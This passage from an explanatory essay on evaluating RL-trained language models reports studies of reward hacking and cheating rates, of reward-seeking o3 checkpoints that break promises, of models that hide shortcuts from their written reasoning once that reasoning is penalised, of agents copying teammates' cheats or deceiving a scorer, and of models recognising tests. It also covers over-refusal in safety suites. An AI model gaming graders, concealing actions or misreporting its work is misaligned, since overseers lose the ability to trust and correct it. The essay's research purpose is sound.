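If the reward depends only on the visible tests, all three programs earn the same reward. On a harder task, the first kind of program can earn a higher reward than the others. If three honest attempts each fail a visible test and a fourth program lists the visible answers, only the fourth earns a reward, and GRPO pushes the model towards listing answers. A benchmark that used only the visible tests would record this as progress.

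### How researchers look for cheating

The first program fails the hidden tests, but so does the second, which contains an ordinary mistake about century years. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates can therefore reflect both cheating and bugs, and someone has to read the programs to tell them apart.

A task with no honest solution gives a clearer signal. If the evaluator adds a visible test that expects "yes" for 2023, but still asks for a correct function, no correct program can pass. A model that passes has followed the test instead of the instructions, when it should have pointed out the contradiction. But such tasks are artificial, and passing the tests may be a reasonable reading of what the user wants most. The pass rate on such tasks also doesn't estimate how often the model cheats on tasks it could solve.

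AI Safety Gridworlds, an earlier set of small grid-based games for reinforcement learning agents, scored agents on a hidden performance measure separate from their visible reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts those games into text tasks for language models.

Neither method catches an agent that gets the right answer by forbidden means, such as looking it up. To catch that, a person or a language model has to review the transcript of what the agent did. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of 1,518 transcripts from 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With an ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. Earlier audits of Cybench, another cybersecurity benchmark, had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful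 attempts. Newer models, different internet access or a stricter definition of cheating could each explain part of the difference.

### Published cheating rates

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. AISI counts as cheating any action that breaks a task's rules or goes outside its scope to reach the goal. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 cybersecurity runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The standard errors are roughly 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points, so the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates probably isn't.

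These are rates of attempted cheating, so AISI's capability scores aren't necessarily too high by the same amount. Staff check the published results by hand, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026).

The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark gives agents ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which they cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

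| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Of the 20 models, the seven with the lowest rates are all from OpenAI and Anthropic. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon is uncertain, but its lead over Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large for noise to plausibly explain. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers are unlikely to have trained on them. The company pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

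OpenAI's models cheated more than Anthropic's in AISI's results, but the newest OpenAI models cheated less in Gray Swan's. The two organisations tested different models on different tasks and defined cheating differently, so this reversal is weak evidence that OpenAI's training improved. Both also tested finished models, so their results don't show whether RL made any of them cheat more.

### Do later checkpoints side with the grader?

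A model that never cheats in a test may be doing what the user wants or what it expects the grader to reward. These are usually the same. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and related behaviour.

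A model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is different from reward hacking. A model can hack its reward by learning one narrow trick, without any notion of a grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave perfectly as long as the grader checks the right things.

The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. None of the documents showed a model acting on them. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers compared how often each used comprehensions:

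gap = rate when the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops − rate when the grader wants loops and users want comprehensions

If the rates were 70% and 30%, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap. The opposing preference is essential because, in early trials with only one stated preference, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

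Højmark and colleagues checked the method on two models that Redwood Research had trained by RLVR until they cheated on coding tasks. For the one based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For the one based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. In a second check, the team trained three models to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method identified the right party for all three on short Python tasks, but on three other sets of tasks the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

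They then tested four checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented EU law. How much they favored one of those other parties over another changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to anyone's stated preferences.

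Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its coding task only by breaking that promise. The documents stated either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
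|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed because it came to believe that honesty would be rewarded. The early checkpoint became more honest with either set of documents, probably because both sets mentioned honesty so often. A second test, in which the model was pressured to falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

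These results come from one RL run of one model family, and from checkpoints without the safety training that a released model receives. The increase was also much less consistent on two of the four main coding evaluations. A small gap in a new model would be hard to interpret, because the documents might have failed to change its beliefs. Even so, comparing checkpoints comes much closer to isolating the effect of RL than any ranking of finished models does.

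### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

The easiest way to detect gaming is to read the model's written reasoning, which sometimes includes the plan. A late o3 checkpoint was asked for a random odd number but found a stray note describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. It wrote in its reasoning that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4.

Models don't always write down that they are gaming the grader. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. AISI also found that models often cheated without reasoning about it and did not reliably admit it when asked.

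Training can make gaming harder to detect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of its reasoning, and RL reinforces either response. Someone who relied on the reasoning alone to detect shortcuts would have missed about one in nine before the accident and more than one in three after it. They might well have taken the 61% fall as a sign that the model had become more honest. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

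When a benchmark checks the model's reasoning, an open plan to cheat is therefore good evidence of gaming, but the lack of one is only weak evidence of honesty. This problem especially affects comparisons before and after RL, because the training may have changed how much the model discloses as well as what it does. Hidden tests and records of the model's actions don't have this weakness. A developer who reports a fall in admitted cheating also needs to say whether training rewarded or penalized the reasoning, which the Google case shows can happen by mistake.

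### Spread to other behaviour

Højmark and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) as evidence that cheating on coding tasks can lead to broader misbehaviour. The Anthropic team first trained a model on synthetic documents about reward hacks, then ran RL in coding environments taken from the company's real training. When the model began to cheat successfully in more than 2% of attempts, its misbehaviour increased on all six of the team's misalignment evaluations. The team compared this run with a second RL run in the same environments that discouraged cheating.

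The timing is good evidence that learning to cheat caused the wider change. But the team had supplied the knowledge of the hacks in advance, so the experiment shows that such spread is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary training. A developer who tested only for cheating on code would have seen just part of the change.

OpenAI later asked whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), two models received the same training data for 95% of the computation. For the other 5%, one continued with standard RL data, while the other had conversations that rewarded beneficial traits, such as admitting uncertainty and accepting correction. According to a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网's *OpenAI新论文* (2026), the second model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations built separately from the training data, and by an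 average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53.

In a narrower version of the experiment, the 5% contained only health conversations. That model beat its baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by an average of 11.3 points, and the improvements extended to reward hacking in code. The other 95% of the data was matched, so this comparison is much better controlled than most in this field.

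The trained model also refused more often on high-risk questions. It still did better when the researchers compared only the questions it answered, but this doesn't fully remove the concern, because a model that declines the hardest questions is scored only on easier ones. The o3 results raise another concern, because a model that had merely learned that graders reward caution and candour would also improve on many of these evaluations. OpenAI has some evidence against that explanation. After further training to give bad medical advice, the model with beneficial traits got worse at medicine, but its behaviour elsewhere deteriorated less than the baseline's.

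RL may not always be the main source of a model's safety behaviour. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to pretraining and SFT, but warns against assuming the same of other model families.

Cheating can also spread between models without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see a teammate's work. Of those who then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when given a new problem and an empty record, compared with 32% of those who had seen only an empty record.

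Having an AI reviewer reject the cheat gave limited protection, since 34% of agents still cheated afterwards. A benchmark that tests one agent at a time could therefore greatly understate how often the same model cheats in a team. Outside experiments, Faisal reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive its scorer, and that agents in the incident attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

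### Models that recognise the test

Every test described so far assumes that a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere, but Højmark and colleagues found transcripts in which that assumption fails. When a prompt described a conflict between a grader's wishes and a user's, some models recognised it as a test and sided with the user because they expected graders to reward that choice. Such a model looks loyal to the user if only its final answer is scored. This is one reason the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating them in the prompt, though they warn that more capable models may notice that too.

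Counting the transcripts in which a model mentions being tested is not enough to detect a model that games its grader. OpenAI uses the term metagaming for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario, and notes that a model can do this without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in real use. Anthropic chose the main case studies for one of its safety audits from transcripts in which the model never mentioned an evaluation, but called this precaution far from enough.

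A simple reminder that cheating is forbidden can change the result. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest of three prompts cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating. The lower rate is relevant to a company that includes such a warning in every prompt, but it is too optimistic for anyone else.

Evaluators can use tasks based on real work, which should give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. In its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the company's Sol model. Such tasks can't remove every sign of a test, and OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limits on what its alignment results can show.

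## How should a broader suite be put together and reported?

A single training run can make a model better at mathematics, worse at following instructions and more likely to guess. To detect all three changes, a developer needs several kinds of test and a way to report the results together. Some developers already use broad suites, but their published scores show how much the reporting can hide.

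### Suites that are already broad

Stanford University began HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) in 2022 to report calibration, robustness, bias and other measures alongside accuracy. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite used while developing models in stages, including RL fine-tuning. The suite tests the reasoning models on mathematics, logic, programming, instruction following, knowledge, chat and safety, but not on abstention, calibration, sycophancy or gaming the grader. OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work for GPT-6 Astra covers some of these missing areas, but only for a finished model.

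The Tülu 3 developers kept some benchmarks unseen until the end, but none of these tested safety. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which covers a later model family from the same institute, reports that gains on development tests largely carried over to unseen ones, and recommends that all developers hold some tests back and name them. Ettinger and colleagues extended the practice to safety, using six safety tests during development and holding back four: StrongREJECT, Toxigen (toxic statements about demographic groups), BBQ (social stereotypes) and WMDP (knowledge useful for building weapons or attacking computers).

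They also released a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after 750 steps of RL and again after 2,300 steps of the same run. The two releases are useful for comparing the model before and after the additional training.

| Test | 750 steps | 2,300 steps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 72.5 | 78.1 | +5.6 |
| IFBench | 47.6 | 68.1 | +20.5 |
| GPQA | 58.1 | 56.7 | −1.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 74.2 | 69.1 | −5.1 |
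| StrongREJECT, safety score | 80.8 | 90.5 | +9.7 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts refused | 25.6 | 71.7 | +46.1 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts answered | 99.7 | 92.3 | −7.4 |
| Average of the six development safety tests | 68.8 | 83.6 | +14.8 |

The model refused far more harmful prompts, including on the unseen StrongREJECT. But it also went from refusing almost none of WildJailbreak's 250 harmless prompts to refusing about 19. The paper's discussion of the longer run names AlpacaEval as the only clear loss, and a reader of the main table would see only the higher safety average.

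That average, which *Tulu 3* (2024) also used, gives very little weight to harmless prompts. They make up half of the WildJailbreak score and a little over half of XSTest, while the other four tests count only safe responses to harmful prompts. A model that refused everything would score 100 on those four, 50 on WildJailbreak and 44 on XSTest, for an average of 82.4. That is well above the 750-step model and within about a point of the 2,300-step model.

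K2-V2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, comes fairly close to this. It has the highest safety average in the same comparison, 88.5, but it answered only 5.7% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. It did much better on XSTest, so WildJailbreak's elaborate style apparently triggers its refusals more than alarming words do.

Averages within a single benchmark can mislead in the same way. According to *The Flaw of Averages* (2025), biology questions dominate the overall score on ARC-Easy, a science test that also covers physics, chemistry and geography. Listing each score separately avoids this problem, but 20 scores can also give a false impression of breadth if many measure the same thing.

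### Do more benchmarks measure more things?

Item response theory (IRT), which comes from the study of human exams, offers a way to check. Researchers start with a table of which models got which questions right. They then estimate the models' abilities and the questions' properties together, choosing values that make the observed results likely. With one ability, the usual formula is

P(right) = σ( a(θ − b) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

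Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which determines how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The multidimensional version gives each model several abilities and each question a separate weight for each one:

P(right) = σ( a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d )

Suppose a question has a weight of 0.2 on the first ability, safety, and 1.5 on the second, reasoning, and d is 0. A model at zero on both abilities has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Raising safety by one unit increases the chance to 55%, while raising reasoning by one unit instead increases it to 82%. The question therefore mostly measures reasoning, even if it comes from a safety benchmark.

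*BenchMIRT*, released by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in September 2026, applied this method to 100 models and more than 34,000 questions from six general reasoning benchmarks and the ten benchmarks in the Olmo 3 safety suite. The method used no information about what each benchmark was supposed to measure. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning, and repeating the analysis gave the same two.

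Most benchmarks matched their purpose, but several did not fit neatly:

- BBQ tracked reasoning much more than safety. One of its questions describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book a taxi, and a model can fail it by losing track of who is who.
- WMDP also tracked reasoning, in reverse. The safety suite counts wrong answers to its questions as safe, so a more knowledgeable model looks less safe.
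- WildJailbreak's harmful prompts were associated with safety and its harmless ones with reasoning.
- HarmBench's requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, were much less associated with safety than its other prompts.

The scores in *Olmo 3* illustrate the WMDP problem. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill did much worse than Qwen3-8B on HarmBench (50.7 against 74.0) but better on WMDP (55.9 against 34.9), presumably because it knew fewer of the answers. If RL fine-tuning made a model better at science, its WMDP score could fall even if its willingness to help with harmful requests stayed the same.

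These findings also weaken the evidence from the four unseen safety tests. Two of them mostly track reasoning, and nearly every model scores close to 100 on Toxigen, so only StrongREJECT provides much independent evidence about refusals. None of the four measures over-refusal.

The analysis can find only dimensions that its benchmarks measure, so it doesn't show that two tests are enough for a suite. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 192 models on eight benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and OR-Bench, and found three factors: refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (correlation 0.01). BenchMIRT's safety suite has no counterpart to TruthfulQA, so it could hardly have found a truthfulness factor.

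HarmBench and SORRY-Bench were nearly redundant, with a correlation of 0.89 between their scores. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench's hardest set (−0.67 to −0.77), so models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A suite that already includes HarmBench therefore gains more from adding OR-Bench than from adding SORRY-Bench.

The contextual harm factor is less well supported. It rests on two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which are the only two in the study graded by string matching. Their scores may correlate partly because they share this grading method.

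Some of the uncertainty comes from the method. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data that IRT was designed for. Human exams typically have thousands of test-takers, while these studies have one or two hundred models, many of them closely related. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted their IRT model separately to two halves of their sample without extra constraints on the estimates, the 25 AdvBench questions that looked most informative in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Adding constraints raised this to 68%.

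*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) analysed HarmBench alone, using models from HELM's safety leaderboard, and found that one dimension was too few to explain the results. Its exploratory analysis could not establish what the extra dimensions were.

Another reason not to design a suite from these dimensions alone is that they describe how released models differ from one another, whereas a developer needs to know how one model changed. Almost every model in *Olmo 3* answers more than 90% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, so those prompts barely separate the models, yet the clearest drawback of the longer RL run showed up on them.

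### Standards for reporting a gain

Scores on each dimension must be comparable for a suite to be useful. Tu and colleagues combine their advice on matching the number of attempts, reporting abstention and calibration, and testing LLM judges into a "tax-aware minimum standard" for RLVR papers. The tax is any side effect that accompanies a gain in accuracy. The standard also requires at least three seeds and recommends summarising the plot of accuracy against attempts by the area under the curve, which depends less on any single number of attempts. To check for contamination, researchers search the training data where they can and use partial-prompt probes of several lengths. At least one test set must show no sign of memorisation.

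The contamination rule is stricter than common practice, since it would treat MATH-500 as a test of memory for many Qwen models. It is also hard to follow. Tu and colleagues used partial-prompt probes in their audit but left out approximate searches of the training data, which require extra infrastructure and access to that data.

Three seeds also seem too few for small tests, where Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs. Although the paper counts weaker safety and instruction following as part of the tax, its final standard requires no safety test. A model could meet this standard even if it had stopped refusing harmful requests, so the standard is a minimum for believing an accuracy gain rather than for trusting the model.

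Chen and colleagues focus more on the questions inside each benchmark. Their abstract lists three principles: sufficient difficulty, balanced evaluation and distributional robustness. The body of the paper groups them differently and adds counterfactual reasoning, as in their problems with altered rules. A mathematics test designed this way would have the same number of problems at each difficulty level and include problems increasingly unlike those used in training. Scores would be reported separately for each level.

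The advice to report scores by difficulty level is sound because the models had nearly equal averages despite large differences on individual levels. This holds even though the near-zero Oracle Performance Gap has more than one explanation. Scores for individual levels are less precise, however. Dividing 500 problems evenly into five levels leaves 100 in each, so a score of 75% has a standard error of 4.3 points on one level, compared with 1.9 on the full test. A test with enough problems for one overall score may need several times as many to report scores by difficulty with similar precision.

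### Consistency over repeated tries

An accuracy score also doesn't show whether a model can repeat its success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures this with 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that test the same skill but change details such as names, order or layout.

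The team at Google sampled six answers per prompt. If c of n answers are right, the chance that k answers drawn from them are all right is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If five of the six answers are right, pass@1 is 83% and pass@4 is 100%, but pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. The main measure, family pass^4, is the product of the four pass^4 values in a family, which gives the chance of getting all 16 answers right.

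| Model | pass@1 | Family pass@4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 100.0 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 100.0 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 99.3 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 98.8 | 18.6 |

Family pass@4, the chance that at least one of the 16 answers is right, barely distinguishes the models. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grows from 6.6 points on pass@1 to 29.4 points on family pass^4, in large part because one wrong answer fails the whole set. If Astra's errors were independent, its pass@1 of 97.8% would give a family pass^4 of only 70%. Its actual score is far higher because its errors are concentrated in a few prompts. Across all models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time and half from prompts it failed only sometimes.

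These percentages don't estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model in a test panel had failed it. They also counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points. They didn't measure how consistent people are. Each person answered an original prompt once, and people were right 90.8% of the time, a figure the best models beat on a single try.

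The study didn't compare models before and after RL, but its measure, pass^k, suits that comparison well. Suppose training takes a model from five right answers in six on a problem to six in six. Pass@4 stays at 100%, so a researcher looking for new abilities would find none, while pass^4 rises from 33% to 100%. Sharpening that barely changes pass@k may therefore be a large improvement for a company that needs the right result every time. Researchers who already sample many answers per question can calculate both measures from them.

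Comparisons need to match the amount of reasoning, because changing Claude Sonnet 5.5 from low to maximum reasoning effort raised its family pass^4 from 35.3% to 67.6% without any training.

### A before-and-after design

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a finished assistant by RLVR on mathematics, and wants to claim that it got better at mathematics without getting noticeably worse at anything else its users need. A suite for that claim might look like this:

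| What training might change | Test | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | contest problems newer than the training data, by difficulty | a gain larger than the noise |
| Consistency | pass^k on the same problems and on variants | a gain, or no loss |
| Science and programming | GPQA and recent LiveCodeBench problems | no loss beyond a stated limit |
| Following instructions | IFBench | the same |
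| Helpfulness | paired preferences, from people or from a judge unrelated to the reward | the same |
| Harmful requests | StrongREJECT or SORRY-Bench | the same, with a tighter limit |
| Harmless requests | OR-Bench | the same |
| Guessing | SimpleQA Verified and unanswerable questions, with calibration | the same |
| Agreeing with users | SycoDrift | the same |
| Gaming the grader | coding tasks with hidden tests, plus a review of transcripts | no increase beyond a stated limit |

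The developer runs every test on the starting model and the trained model, with the same prompts, software and reasoning budget, and publishes every row. It sets the limits before seeing any results and keeps at least one test in each important row unused until training is over.

Showing that training caused no loss requires a different statistical test from showing a gain. Researchers often report that a score did not fall significantly, but a small benchmark will rarely reveal a significant fall even when the loss is serious. Suppose a model answers 90% of 250 harmless prompts both before and after training. The standard error of the difference is 2.7 points, so the data would still be compatible with a true loss of 4 points.

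To claim that training did little harm, the developer has to rule out any loss larger than a chosen limit δ. With n separate prompts per model and a success rate near p, the number needed is

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 0.842)² / δ²

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly ruling out a loss of δ to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of ruling it out when the true loss is zero. For p = 90% and δ = 3 points, n is 2 × 0.09 × 6.18 / 0.0009, or about 1,240 prompts per model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a version of OR-Bench's hard set with 1,318 prompts, which is just enough, but XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts, which is too few.

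Testing both models on the same prompts usually reduces the number of prompts needed. If training changes the result on 8% of prompts, with equal numbers of gains and losses, the developer can replace 2 × p(1 − p), which is 0.18 here, with 0.08. About 550 prompts are then enough.

With 1,240 separate prompts per model and a starting score of 90%, results might look like this:

| Score after training | Measured loss | Plausible range for the true loss | Conclusion |
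|---|---|---|---|
| 89.5 | 0.5 | up to 2.5 | a 3-point loss is ruled out |
| 88.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 to 4.1 | undecided |
| 84.0 | 6.0 | 3.8 to 8.2 | the loss exceeds the limit |

The middle row is the one current papers are most likely to describe as "no significant change". They should instead report that the test was too small to show whether there was a change.

The limit depends on how serious a failure is. Three points may be acceptable for harmless requests, but if a model helps with 2% of harmful requests, a 3-point rise means it helps with them two and a half times as often. Ruling out a 1-point rise from 2% takes about 2,400 prompts per model. A test on which models score near 50%, as many do on IFBench, needs about 3,400 prompts to rule out a 3-point loss. IFBench has 300 prompts, enough to rule out only a loss of about 10 points, unless pairing removes much of the noise.

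### Cost and false alarms

Testing more abilities makes it harder to support a claim about all of them. Suppose the developer wants to claim that none of eight scores fell by more than 3 points. Because all eight tests must pass, the risk of a false claim stays at 5% or less without any correction for multiple testing. But if each test has an 80% chance of passing when training did no harm, and the tests are independent, the chance that all eight pass is 0.8⁸, or 17%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 2,540 prompts per test for each model, roughly double the original number.

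A developer who runs more tests for harm gets more false alarms. Holm's correction reduces them but also makes real losses easier to miss. When missing a loss would be worse than running an unnecessary check, repeating any test with a worrying result on fresh prompts is better than applying the correction.

A broader suite can require fewer answers than a single math benchmark. Eight tests with 1,240 prompts each take about 20,000 answers from the two models together, while scoring the same models on MATH-500 with 32 answers per question takes 32,000. Grading the broader tests probably costs more, because many of them need an LLM judge or a person. Evaluation still took 10% to 20% of the computing budget when Ettinger and colleagues developed the recipe for their 7-billion-parameter model. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues estimate in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*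 that running modern safety suites in full takes around 100,000 responses, most of which do little to help rank the models.

IRT can make these tests much shorter by choosing the questions that are most informative at roughly the model's ability level. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the full score on several safety benchmarks from about ten such questions, cutting the cost by 97% to 99%. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) reports higher validity and less variance on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, with one-fiftieth of the questions.

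Shortened tests seem best suited to choosing checkpoints during training. They estimate the full score from patterns found in other models, and RL fine-tuning may break those patterns, for example by making a model decline harmless prompts written in one style. Shortening a test also starts by removing questions that nearly every model passes, although a sudden failure on those questions may be the clearest sign of damage.

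Fonseca Rivera and colleagues offer a partial safeguard that flags models with improbable patterns of results, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it caught at least 80% of cases in which they had told a model to be unusually cautious on only some prompts. The full tests are still safer for a final claim that training did no harm.

### When a narrow suite is enough

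Many RLVR papers don't need most of a broad suite. A researcher who proposes a change to GRPO may only want to know whether it learns mathematics faster than ordinary GRPO from the same data. The trained model may never have a user, and both versions may affect refusals in much the same way. Spending the evaluation budget on six more training runs of each method would then give stronger evidence about learning speed than adding a safety suite. A broad suite would also give the researcher more scores from which to pick a favourable one.

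Adding a test to a standard suite can make models worse, because developers optimise for it. Ettinger and colleagues admit that they are "incentivized to maximize the benchmark" with AlpacaEval, although they dislike the style of the answers that score well.

Broad suites are noisy as well. Ettinger and colleagues found a standard deviation between repeated runs of 1.5 points on GPQA and 1.2 on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.2 on MMLU. These figures exclude noise from the choice of questions. Settings add further variation, and *Olmo 3* itself gives K2-V2 an IFEval score of 85.3 in one table and 68.7 in another. Errors like this are harder to notice among so many scores, and readers can trace them only if the developer publishes the settings and the individual answers.

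These are good reasons to match the suite to the claim:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This algorithm learns mathematics better than that one | the same data and starting model, several training runs of each, and fresh mathematics problems |
| Training improved the model's mathematics | a well-measured starting score, matched budgets, a contamination check and results by difficulty |
| Training improved reasoning | the same, plus subjects and answer formats that the reward didn't cover |
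| Training did no harm to certain abilities | a large enough test of each one, with a limit set in advance |
| The model is a better assistant | the full before-and-after profile, including consistency, refusals, guessing and gaming the grader |

The narrow suite becomes a problem when a paper's evidence belongs in the first row but its title or abstract makes a claim from the third. Researchers can fix this by adding tests or by narrowing the claim, which requires no new experiments. A narrow suite is harder to justify when they also release the trained model for general use, because the people who download it will rely on abilities that the paper never tested.
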